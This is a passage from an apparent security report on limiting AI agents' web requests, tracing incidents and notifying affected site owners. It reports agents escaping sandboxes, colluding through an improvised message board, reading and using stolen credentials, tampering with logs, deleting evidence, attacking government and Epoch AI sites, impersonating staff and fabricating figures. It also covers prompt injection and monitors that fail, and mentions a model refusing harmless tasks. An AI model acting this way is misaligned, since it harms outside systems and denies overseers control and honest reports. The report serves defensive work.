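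Allowing only GET requests blocks most bookings, posts and deletions on unfamiliar sites, along with some harmless searches. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, describes how OpenAI's research agents still found a way to write data under this rule. The rule also lets through attacks that fit in a GET request, like the injection attempt at the Department of Education, which put extra text in the field for a state's number.

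A stricter rule would have blocked that injection and probably most of the odd values that came before it. The field should contain one of a few dozen numbers, and the proxy could have rejected anything else. But writing such a rule requires knowing how the site works. The travel company can write one for the airline, whose interface is documented, but not for 600 hotel websites.

A cruder rule for the hotels would block any address with values after a question mark, except on booking pages that staff have checked. This would block some ordinary pages. It would also block an address like Fielding's "page?do=delete", but not one that puts the same command before the question mark.

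A permitted address may also redirect the agent to another site. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives this as one reason a list of trusted sites isn't enough. The proxy should treat each redirect as a new request and check it against every rule. Some hotels send visitors to an outside company's booking page, and those links won't work until staff approve that company.

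The proxy must also check the IP address behind each host name. Whoever controls a name can point it at any machine, including one inside the travel company's own network. The proxy should look up the name, refuse private addresses and connect to the address it has checked, because another lookup may return a different address.

### Keys and human approval

The proxy can store the keys so that the agent doesn't need to hold any. Each host can have a separate key with only the permissions the task needs, which the proxy adds only to requests for that host. A hijacked agent then can't read the airline key or send it elsewhere, and the company can cancel that key without stopping the other tools. But the agent can still misuse the key at the airline, because the proxy adds it to any request to the airline that the other rules permit.

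Agents can also use keys they find. Fortune reported that one of the keys OpenAI's agents used to get FBI crime data came from an obscure code-sharing page on GitHub. A proxy can remove any key or login cookie that it didn't add itself. It can't easily recognise a key inside an address, which is another reason to restrict the values after the question mark.

The operator can require a person's approval for requests that change data. The company's program holds the request, shows someone a description of what it will do, and sends it only if they agree. The program should build the description from the request itself, because a hijacked model could describe a cancellation as a booking.

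Approval takes time, and OpenAI notes that frequent warnings can train users to click through them without thinking. The travel company should therefore require approval for bookings, cancellations and payments, but not for every page the agent opens. But then nobody will review a GET request that deletes something.

### Counting requests together

Every request in a flood can pass all of these checks, so the operator also has to limit the number of requests. In the Trajectory Labs test, about 40 agents sent 36,411 requests in three hours. That is 3.4 requests a second in total, but only about one every 12 seconds per agent.

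If the agents shared the load evenly, a cap of one request a second for each agent would never have blocked any requests. It would have allowed up to 432,000 in the same three hours. A cap of one request a second across all agents would have limited the total to 10,800. A total allowance of 1,000 requests for all agents would have run out in about five minutes.

The proxy should keep one count of requests for each destination, covering every agent, tool and network address the operator uses. Redirects, automatic retries and the images on a page count, because the site has to serve them too.

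When agents share a request budget, one faulty agent can use up the requests the others need, so each conversation also needs its own smaller cap. A budget also does little against an attack that takes only a few requests. The 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, including the attacks, would have fit within a budget of 1,000.

### Keeping planted text out of the plan

These controls check a request after the model has written it. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, instead prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it as building on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models.

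Suppose a customer asks the travel company's agent whether the hotel in Porto has parking. A planning model reads the question and the tool descriptions, but never the hotel's page. It writes a short program that gets the hotel's address from the company's records, fetches the page, extracts the parking details and replies. A separate model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns only the parking details. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source. A review planted on the page can produce a wrong answer about parking, but it can't add a step that contacts a rival hotel, because the planning model wrote the steps without seeing the review.

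Planted text can still change a value that one of the steps uses. If the plan is to open whatever link the page gives for parking, the text planted in the review can supply that link. CaMeL therefore checks the labels against a policy before each tool call. The travel company's policy could require any link taken from a page to lead to the same hotel's site. This resembles Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, which keeps each permission attached to the thing it applies to.

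In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in teams of agents, where one agent assigns parts of a task to others. They adapted AgentDojo and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and design.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With CaMeL extended to messages between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
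| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On average, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Every attack that still worked relied on one agent passing planted text to another as part of an instruction. The extended version sends such text through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner can't read, and no attack succeeded against it. The researchers ran CaMeL without its policy checks, so these figures measure how well it protects the plan, but not how well a policy would protect the values in it.

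The added security made the agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models tested. The extension lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the planner has to write code for a tool's output before seeing any of it, so someone must describe the exact format in advance. That is easy for the airline's interface but harder for 600 websites with different layouts.

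Agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking have a bigger problem, because the planner must predict what might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version whose planner writes a branch for every situation it predicts. This version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Deceptive content on the screen could still push the agent into a branch the attacker preferred, such as one leading to a malicious website.

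A fixed plan may also restrain an agent that nobody has hijacked. If the hotel's page returns an error, the plan has no step for trying odd addresses. But an operator who lets the planner write a new plan after each failure loses much of this benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured attacks through planted text, so their results don't show how large this benefit is.

### OpenAI's check on addresses

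OpenAI described a different check in January 2026. Before ChatGPT opens an address automatically, the software looks for that exact address in an index of the public web. The crawler that builds the index has no access to users' conversations. ChatGPT can open the address if it is in the index. Otherwise, ChatGPT tries another site, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open the address.

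OpenAI built the check to stop ChatGPT from leaking private data in a web address. An attacker might plant text telling the model to open an address that ends with the user's email, then read the email in a server log. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain that email.

The check also gives outside websites some protection, because an agent that invents addresses to probe a site will mostly produce ones the crawler has never seen. But a public address can still be harmful, like the attack links Zalewski posted for crawlers in 2001, and checking an address doesn't limit how often the agent opens it. OpenAI also warns that a page may pass the check and still contain harmful instructions.

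Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* calls the check a significant improvement but says that small leaks remain possible. The post is by a researcher who reported the original leak to OpenAI in 2023 and whose main practical worry is that some of the company's developers may not use the check. An earlier version of it was missing from OpenAI's Mac and iPhone apps. The post suggests saving each reply for a few minutes so that the agent doesn't request the same address repeatedly. This is meant to limit leaks, but it would also reduce the load on the website.

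Other recent restrictions have the same purpose. Willison reports that OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in July, limits outgoing requests that could carry sensitive data. He also reports that Anthropic stopped its fetch tool from following links on pages it had fetched, after a demonstration that extracted a user's name, home city and employer. But Anthropic's developer guide describes a tool that can follow such links, so operators should test whether their own version does.

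According to GitLab, operators built most of their allowlists to stop data from leaving. Such a rule may let through a flood of requests or an exploit, because neither has to contain secret data.

### What training and classifiers add

Newer models resist planted instructions much better than older ones. When Peters-Gill and colleagues tested models without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. Attacks also rarely succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Fable 5, but those results are harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of its ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attacker's tasks either. Fable 5 often refused even harmless tasks in this test, perhaps because they resembled a test of planted instructions.

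GPT-5.5 had a high completion rate and no attack on it succeeded, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against treating it as immune. They cite a large test in which attackers adapted their methods and succeeded at least sometimes against every leading model. CAISI's much older tests also support this caution. Even for the attacks tested here, no successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. At a rate of 0.4%, the travel company's agent would be hijacked about 20 times if it read a planted review in 5,000 conversations.

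A classifier, a separate model that checks for dangerous text or actions, can catch some of what training misses, but it can also fail. Chen and colleagues cite EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a single email got past such a classifier and made Copilot send out company data.

Developers have also begun to check the agent's actions, which can catch attacks that weren't prompted by planted text. Anthropic has built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape its test environments, blocks the action before the tool call runs, and ends the task. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a detection or false-alarm rate. OpenAI ran its own reviewing model on records from the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but didn't publish the share.

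OpenAI still has the best measurement for agents that attack unprompted. Its product's instructions and software reduced attacks more than a hundredfold, but this result comes from a single set of hacking tasks, and something would still need to stop the remaining attacks. Better models and classifiers will reduce how often the proxy has to refuse a request, but an operator can't know in advance which attacks they will miss.

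### A request policy for the travel company

The policy below is for the live agent and assumes that the company sells rooms in 600 hotels, handles up to 50 conversations at once and runs all three tools itself. A fetching tool on the model supplier's servers would bypass the company's proxy. The numbers are invented starting points, which the company should adjust after seeing normal use.

| Rule | Page fetcher | Booking system | Airline interface |
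|---|---|---|---|
| Destinations | Websites of the 600 hotels, by name. No archives, link scanners, translators or forums | One internal server | One airline's server |
| Methods and paths | GET only. No values after a question mark, except dates and guest numbers on booking pages that staff have checked | GET for availability, POST for new bookings, DELETE for bookings made in the same conversation | GET for flight searches, POST for bookings. Every field must match the airline's documentation |
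| Redirects | At most three, each checked against every rule | None | None |
| Resolved address | Public addresses only | The server's own internal address | Public addresses only |
| Credentials | None. The proxy removes any key or cookie | An account that can't open other customers' bookings | A key for searches and bookings only |
| Budget per conversation | 20 requests | 30 requests | 10 requests |
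| Shared budget | One request every two seconds and 500 a day for each hotel; 20,000 a day in all | Five requests a second | Half the airline's own limit |
| Approval | None | The customer confirms each booking or cancellation | The customer confirms the flight, names and price |

Under this policy, no hotel gets more than 500 requests in a day, compared with the 900,000 that 50 unrestricted copies of the agent could send in a night. The policy also caps total requests, because 500 to each of 600 hotels would still be 300,000 a day. If the proxy also caches each page for an hour, customers should rarely reach the limits.

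The policy would stop a hijacked agent from contacting a rival hotel outside the list. It would also block most of the odd addresses that a stuck agent might try, and remove any key that the agent found on a page and sent in a header. The 600 listed hotels could still be attacked through a request with an ordinary-looking path, so protecting a badly built hotel website would still depend partly on how the model behaves.

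When the proxy refuses a request, it should tell the agent that the company doesn't allow that request and that "I couldn't find this" is an acceptable answer. An unexplained error might lead the agent to look for a way around the refusal. After three refusals in one conversation, the program should end the agent's run and transfer the customer to a member of staff.

### Checking that a forbidden request fails

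A restriction may be stated without being enforced. Irregular wrote in its prompts that machines had no internet access, when in fact they did. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check before every evaluation that the machines are isolated.

As in its test, the travel company can use its own outside server, which must be off the allowlist and record everything it receives. Before testing the block, staff should reach the server from an ordinary laptop to confirm that it works, then send a permitted request from the agent's machine to confirm that the agent's connection works. Otherwise, they could mistake a broken cable for a successful block.

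Next, staff should send forbidden requests from the agent's machine and through each tool, each breaking only one rule. They should try to reach the recording server by name, by numerical address and through any approved service that might fetch pages. To test the other rules, the company can temporarily add its own test site to the allowlist. Staff can send that site one request with a forbidden method, one with a forbidden value and one with a dummy key, and have the site redirect the agent to the recording server. They should also run several agents against the site at once, each below its own limit, until their combined total exceeds the shared budget.

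An error message on the agent's side doesn't prove that a request failed. The request may have reached the server and only the reply been lost, in which case a real website would still have been attacked. Staff should confirm that the forbidden request is missing from the receiving server's log and that the proxy's log shows a refusal under the right rule. If the proxy refused a POST because the host wasn't on the list of allowed hosts, the rule against POST hasn't been tested.

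They should also switch the proxy off and check that all traffic from the agent stops. If requests go out directly instead, a crash of the proxy would remove every limit at once.

These requests test only the routes that somebody thought of. Anthropic also recommends having the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. People should closely supervise this test, which should run without an internet connection and ideally inside another sandbox. They should tell the model to stop and report if it gets out.

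A successful check can also go out of date quickly. After OpenAI rebuilt its package manager in July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, according to OpenAI's timeline. About 35 hours later, an agent reached the internet. The travel company should therefore repeat its checks before each test and after every change to the list, the proxy or the tools, and keep the agent switched off if any forbidden request arrives.

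## Watching the run, stopping it and telling those affected

Suppose the hotel in Porto complains to the travel company that someone sent its booking page a database command at 14:07. The source address belongs to the company's cloud server, and up to 50 conversations were running at that moment. The company needs to know which conversation sent the request, what the agent had read beforehand, and whether other hotels received the same command.

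### Tracing a request to its cause

The company's proxy handles every outgoing request, so the record should start there. For each request, the proxy should store the time, the method, the full URL, the headers and body, the IP address it connected to, the rule it applied, and the status and size of the reply. It should also record which run and which tool call the request came from. The company's program can number both and pass the numbers to the proxy in an internal header, which the proxy removes before forwarding the request.

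An agent that writes its own code can send thousands of requests from one tool call, and the code may omit or fake the header, so each run should have its own login to the proxy. According to OpenAI, many of its research agents shared one credential for the service that supplied their software, so the credential alone could not show which agent had made a request.

The company's program should save the whole conversation in order, along with the source of each tool result, the model's version and the model's instructions. Staff can then trace the hotel's complaint to a line in the proxy's log, find the matching tool call and read the model's earlier input. If that input includes a review with planted instructions, the review is the likely cause. To check, staff can rerun the saved conversation against a stand-in for the hotel's website, perhaps 20 times each with and without the review.

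All times should be in UTC. The Medicare intrusion happened on 18 June in UTC but on 19 June in Australian time, and two organisations comparing logs kept in different time zones can easily miss a match like that.

A log this detailed contains passwords and customers' details, so the company should restrict who can read it and store a fingerprint of each key (a code computed from the key) instead of the key itself. Keeping the log for a year seems a sensible starting point, though European privacy law requires a good reason for keeping customers' details that long. Anthropic's review in July found an intrusion from April, and the records of it would already have been deleted if the log had been kept for only 30 days.

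The agent must not be able to change the log. METR and Redwood Research found that agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says none of the attempts it found affected the records its monitors use. But agents also read the credentials of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. METR argues that developers should treat such tools as security-critical infrastructure. For the travel company, this means sending each log entry to a machine where the agent has no account and nobody can edit old entries.

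### Signs that should stop a run

In a test, a request to a host outside the scope should end the run even if the proxy refused it, because nothing in the task requires another host. The live policy allows three refusals because hotel pages often link to outside booking companies, which makes a single refusal weaker evidence of a problem than it is in a test.

A credential that nobody issued is a stronger sign, since an agent is unlikely to send one by accident. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes a model that was looking up earnings figures. The model searched for exposed keys and used them without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up. A user who saw only the answer would have had no reason to suspect this.

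An agent that only retrieves data should not be sending attack strings, such as database commands. A filter that looks for apostrophes, which many injections contain, will sometimes stop a harmless request that includes a name like O'Brien, so the filter should look for longer patterns. An agent assigned to find security flaws will normally send attack strings, so monitoring should focus on which hosts receive them.

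A burst of errors followed by odd parameters can come shortly before an attack. At the US Department of Education, agents entered odd values for about 40 seconds before the injection. If that day's 200,000 requests were evenly spread, the agents sent about 90 in those 40 seconds. A person couldn't review them fast enough, so the program has to pause the run itself. It might pause when one site returns five errors in a minute and an agent then enters a value that neither the customer nor the page supplied.

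The model's written reasoning can also give a warning. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real, and a second model monitoring that reasoning could have stopped it there. OpenAI says its current monitor of this kind would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it made that judgement in hindsight, about a known attack. METR reports that one of its staff and a researcher from Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system during three weeks of testing.

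### How long detection and notice took

The dates below come mainly from the organisations' own reports. Those for the Medicare portal are in Australian time and come largely from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI | Anthropic's first three cases | OpenAI and the Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful act | 8 July, agents regain internet access; 11 July, first data taken from Hugging Face's servers | 25 July | April | 19 June |
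| First warning | Late May, then 27 June and 5 July | 28 July | None acted on before the review | None known |
| Detection | 19 July; link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 28 July | 23–24 July | By 12 August |
| Containment | Began 19 July | 28 July | 23 July | No date given for the run; portal offline 15 September |
| Notice to third party | 20 July | By 4 August | 27 July | 10 September |
| Public disclosure | 21 July | 4 August | 30 July | 24 September, by the government |
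| First act to detection | 11 days | 3 days | 85–114 days | Up to 54 days |
| Detection to notice | 1 day | At most 7 days | 3 days | At least 29 days |

AISI contained its incident fastest because the alert reached people who could act on it. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines. But the alert came from general security monitoring, which detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. By then, agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days, and ordinary connections might not have set off the alert.

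OpenAI had more warning. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. The alert on 27 June came 11 days before the Hugging Face intrusion began on 8 July. Responders traced the alert to agents exchanging messages and moving through the network, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After the alert on 5 July, staff took the compromised service offline and revoked credentials. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how significant the message board was, and tests resumed two days later.

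On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. A pause at 12:33 would have come two hours before the agents read the secrets. But OpenAI connected the alert to ExploitGym only later, and the rule can work only if staff can tell from the logs which runs to pause.

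Most of Anthropic's delay came before it began its review. Its records had contained the evidence since April, but it started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. It then found all three incidents within a day, and most of the time before it notified the owners was a weekend. The Medicare intrusion also went unnoticed until a later review, but OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell the agency.

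### Stopping on a weak signal

OpenAI hasn't explained why its staff let the run continue on 27 June, but there is a reasonable argument against stopping at every alert. Suppose one run in 1,000 attacks an outside site, and a warning sign appears in 90% of those runs but also in 2% of harmless ones. In 10,000 runs, the sign would flag nine attacks and about 200 harmless runs. A tester who shut down the whole test at every alert would never finish it.

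Pausing only the flagged run takes much less time. In the travel company's test of 300 runs, a 2% false-alarm rate would mean about six pauses. At half an hour each, checking them would take staff about three hours, and the schedule has more than 11 hours to spare. A harmless run can continue from its saved state. A confirmed attack should count as a result, because leaving it out would make the agent look safer than it is.

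The tester should stop every run if a request may have got out, or if agents are passing messages to one another. Such messages also put the results in doubt. By late June, agents in ExploitGym were sharing commands and credentials, so their scores no longer measured what each could do alone. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June, it would have lost results it could hardly have trusted.

Long pauses do more harm, because outsiders can't measure how dangerous a new model is while testing is stopped. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that it lifted the pause at the end of August. Better controls over individual runs make such pauses less necessary, and OpenAI is building tools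 to stop runs by agent, task or type of work.

A false alarm in the travel company's live service does very little harm, because a member of staff can take over the conversation. So the company can act on weaker signs there than it would in a test.

### From the alert to a list of victims

To stop a run, staff should block its traffic at the proxy and then freeze its machine, without deleting anything. They also need a list of every copy of the agent. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported shutting down all work involving the model family behind the attack, but it found another version running six days later.

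The next step is to copy the evidence, including logs, conversations, disks and anything the agent stored on outside services. This is urgent because agents may delete it. On 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the runs, the agents deleted some of what they had created. Preserved files from an account on another service also helped to identify a victim. They contained Hugging Face credentials, which led OpenAI to contact Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after its own investigation, so the companies realised they might be investigating the same attack.

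The travel company can then cancel the agent's staff account and ask the airline to replace its key. If the agent found or stole other credentials, usually only their owners can cancel them. Staff shouldn't try a stolen key to see whether it still works, because that would be another unauthorised login. They should contact its owner immediately, without waiting for the investigation to finish.

To find everyone the agent reached, staff should search the logs for every destination, including those where an attack failed. If the agent used a page-fetching service, the real target may appear only inside the address or body of the request. Some victims may not appear in the logs at all, like the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious package.

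### Telling the owners

OpenAI sent its notice about the Medicare portal by email at 2:42 am on 10 September to an address where Services Australia receives security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon. They began checking the flaw on Monday, confirmed it on Tuesday and took the portal offline that evening, more than five and a half days after the email arrived. The prime minister's office heard about it after nine days. The government caused some of this delay, but a phone call to the agency's head of security would probably have prevented much of it.

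OpenAI accepted that it should have told Australia in mid-August, when it first learned of the suspected breaches. It said it had needed time to investigate and wanted to give a full account, Smalley and Greig report, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner and kept the agencies updated. Albanese objected to both the delay and the way OpenAI had given notice, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that Jason Kwon apologised to a parliamentary hearing on 6 October for both the intrusions and OpenAI's response to them.

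The notice was inaccurate despite the wait. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this and rated the impact as low. But the later statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) lists credentials among what the model retrieved. An early notice may also contain mistakes, but the owner can start protecting the system while the operator corrects them.

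The travel company should phone and email the hotel within a day of confirming the attack, and ask for a reply. If nobody answers, it can ask Portugal's national cybersecurity centre for help. The notice should give the times, the source addresses and the requests themselves, and say what the agent read or changed and whether any copies remain. It should also state what the company doesn't yet know and name someone the hotel can call.

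Few laws require the company to send such a notice. Data-breach laws mostly place the duty on the organisation responsible for the exposed data. If an agent steals a hotel's guest list, the duty falls on the hotel, which may never learn of the theft unless the company tells it.

The travel company would have its own duty to report if its customers' data had leaked, and its contract with the airline may require it to report any misuse of the key. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain serious safety incidents to the state, but not to the owner of the attacked system. In Australia, according to the minister's briefing, the Medicare intrusion had no regulatory implications. The government's planned reporting law might close that gap.

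### Clearing up, looking back and publishing

An agent may use what another agent leaves behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code from the earlier attack in a readable part of a cache, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. It also disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages.

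The owner of an affected system should decide what to remove and when, because the owner may need what the agent left there as evidence. The operator shouldn't use the agent's access to log back in and clean up. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

The operator should then search its older runs for the same signs. AISI combined automated scanning of its 122 runs with expert review, and it is also auditing past tests. Anthropic's fourth incident showed that one search may not be enough.

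OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released in September, sets out the company's plans for publishing cases. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those that may require notice to a third party, have no fixed deadline. The Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore sets no deadline for many of the cases that matter most to outsiders.

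An owner may also want to delay publication. The head of security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both agreed. Owners need time to fix a flaw, but a permanent veto could keep an incident secret from others with the same weakness. The travel company could agree with the hotel to publish 30 days after the fix, and to leave out the hotel's name if the hotel prefers.

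An operator that investigates itself also decides which incidents to acknowledge. OpenAI has acknowledged some only after outsiders reported them, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by major developers' agents and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. These researchers would need broad access, including the ability to run the models involved.

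## What the owner of a targeted site can do

The owner of a targeted site may have to respond to an attack before the agents' operator knows about it. On 20 October 2026, staff at Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, noticed suspicious traffic on their website. About 40 agents were looking for administrators' passwords and for private test records from FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems. Trajectory Labs, the AI safety company running the agents, found out only the next morning, when its researchers read the transcripts.

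### What Epoch AI saw

Trajectory Labs tested whether agents would break rules when their task was impossible. It asked them for the official answers to ten FrontierMath problems that don't exist, according to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*. Interia GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that the instructions repeatedly told the agents never to stop or give up, and that the model's built-in safeguards were on. Nobody had told the agents to break into anything, and Trajectory Labs hadn't asked for Epoch's consent.

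Epoch responded by opening a hotline where the agents could write to its staff. In three hours they sent 487 messages, some in the names of real Epoch employees and others supposedly from engineers or auditors who needed the data. The 36,411 requests they sent in that time went to a decoy endpoint, an address planted to attract them.

The two organisations then agreed to continue on a local copy of the site, and later on the live site again.

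| Date in 2026 | Where the agents were meant to work | Epoch's consent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October | Live site | None | Over 200 attempts to reach FrontierMath logs, attempted SQL injection and impersonation of staff |
| 23 October | Local copy | For the copy only | Some agents got past the restrictions and reached the live site |
| From 26 October | Live internet | Yes | Over 65,000 requests to the decoy, with more attempted injections and impersonation |
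| Last phase | Machines with no network | Not needed | Agents switched off a mock network control in all three completed runs |

Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) states that the agents accessed no private data. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, Trajectory Labs paused all its misalignment tests on 2 November until it could assess the risks, and admitted that it should have had consent and better monitoring. Tom's Hardware reports that Trajectory Labs now recommends isolated environments even for tests unrelated to hacking.

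Some details are uncertain. Punto Informatico reports 80 agents, perhaps because it counts later runs. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch did not verify this.

The agents had orders never to give up, so the case is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents attack. It is more useful for showing what a site owner sees. The agents behaved much the same before and after Epoch agreed to the experiment, so an owner can't tell from the traffic alone whether a test has permission.

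### What a request reveals about its sender

Public registers show which company controls a request's source address. Search engine companies and several AI developers publish the addresses their crawlers use, so an owner can check whether a request labelled as Google's came from Google. For most other agents, the register shows only a cloud provider, which rents the same addresses to one customer after another. The provider may know which customer had an address at a given time, but it will usually pass a complaint on to the customer without telling the site owner who that is.

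The sender also writes the software name in the request's headers, so an agent that can run its own code can claim to be any browser. A name typed into a form is just as unreliable. TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites* (2026) describes an agent that set up a temporary mailbox and tried to get a key from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis under the name "OpenAI Research". Someone who wanted to blame OpenAI could have given the same name.

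The owner can often learn more from the order of the requests, because a conventional scanner works through a fixed list, while an agent reads each error message and changes its next request. The subject of the requests also helps. The agents in Canada attacked an archive to get century-old divorce records, which few criminals would do. A narrow series of searches that ends in an attack string suggests an agent that is stuck on a task.

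A site owner can infer very little from an attack string alone. Canada's cyber agency said that government websites routinely receive such requests, according to BetaKit's *“No indication” AI agents breached government systems following attack attempt* (2026). Kommersant's *ИИ-агенты пытались взломать правительственные сайты США и Канады* adds that different agents can use the same tactics, so matching tactics don't reliably identify an operator.

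Owners can see these patterns only if they keep their logs long enough. The US Department of Education heard on 25 September about requests from 17 June, 100 days earlier. If it had deleted its logs after 90 days, it could not have checked those requests.

### Relays and hijacked agents

When an agent uses a relay, the site's owner can trace requests past the relay's address only with the relay's records. Some relays publish their records, like the link scanner whose reports Cable and colleagues searched. An owner who finds odd requests from such a service can search its records for the site's name. The operator of a private relay may keep no records or refuse to share them.

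A hijacked agent is harder to recognise, because its address and keys are genuine. Krebs on Security's *How AI Assistants are Moving the Security Goalposts* (2026) describes a similar problem with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer. Some users had left its control page open to the internet. The penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly warned that an intruder could steal data through the agent's existing connections in a way that looks like normal traffic.

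In 2025, CAISI showed that combining a hijacking attack with two software flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent let it control the agent's computer for the session. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this would have let an attacker impersonate the user on any other site where the user had logged in. The attacker's requests to those sites would have come from a known customer's account in a valid session. The full attack worked about half the time.

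The owner can still decide which customer requests need an extra check. A site can require a fresh login or a code from the customer's phone before it deletes an account, changes an email address or accepts an unusually large order. This protects the customer only if the agent can't supply the code itself.

### Signed requests

A method called Web Bot Auth lets an owner check who sent a request without relying on its address or software name. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, has been developing it since 2025. It builds on an existing standard for signing web messages. If the travel company adopted it, a request to the hotel in Porto would work like this:

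1. The company creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key on its proxy and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests the hotel's page, the proxy lists what the signature will cover. The list includes the hotel's host name, the time of signing, an expiry time and an identifier for the key.
3. The proxy signs this information with the private key. It then adds the signature, the list and the address of the key directory to the request's headers.
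4. The hotel's server, or a security service in front of it, gets the public key from the directory and uses it to check the signature. It also checks that the host name is its own and that the signature hasn't expired.
5. If the checks succeed, the hotel applies its rules for the travel company. Otherwise it treats the sender as unknown.

OpenAI has signed ChatGPT agent's requests since 2025, and the browser that Amazon hosts for other companies' agents can sign theirs. Cloudflare, Akamai and Amazon's web firewall can check these signatures for the sites they protect, so a small hotel that uses one of these services doesn't have to write its own software to check them. But many legitimate agents still don't sign their requests, so a missing signature is weak evidence of bad intent.

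A valid signature proves that someone with the private key recently signed a request for this host. It wouldn't be valid at another hotel's site, because the host name would be different. But if the signature covers only the host name and the times, someone who copied the headers could attach them to a different request to the same hotel until the signature expired. The signer could prevent most such reuse by also signing the method and full address, and including a number that the hotel accepts only once.

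The signature also may not identify the business behind the agent. If the travel company rents a hosted browser that signs with the host's key, the hotel learns who runs the browser and has to ask the host about its customer.

A signature also doesn't show whether someone has hijacked the agent. The proxy signs the request prompted by a planted review just as it signs any other. An owner who lets signed requests skip security checks would repeat the mistake that let attacks in through Google's crawler. The owner should instead use the signature to identify which operator to contact, and to limit or block that operator without blocking everyone else in the same cloud.

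### Blocking, rate limits and their cost

Blocking an address works best when an attack comes through one relay. The Department of Education could have stopped the flood of 17 June by blocking the Portuguese archive, though this would also have prevented the archive from saving the department's pages. Blocking a whole cloud provider turns away many more legitimate visitors, including the travel company's agent.

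Limiting the number of requests from each visitor works badly when the requests come from many addresses. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode'* reports that a decoy server run by the security company Symantec received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. If there were 20,000 addresses, each would have sent only about six requests on average, too few to trigger most limits.

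An owner can instead limit use of the function that puts a heavy load on the server. The hotel might allow 60 price searches a minute from all unknown visitors together, however many addresses they use. It should keep a separate allowance for logged-in guests and agents it recognises, so that a flood of requests from unknown visitors doesn't block them. Saving the results of common searches for a few minutes would reduce the load further.

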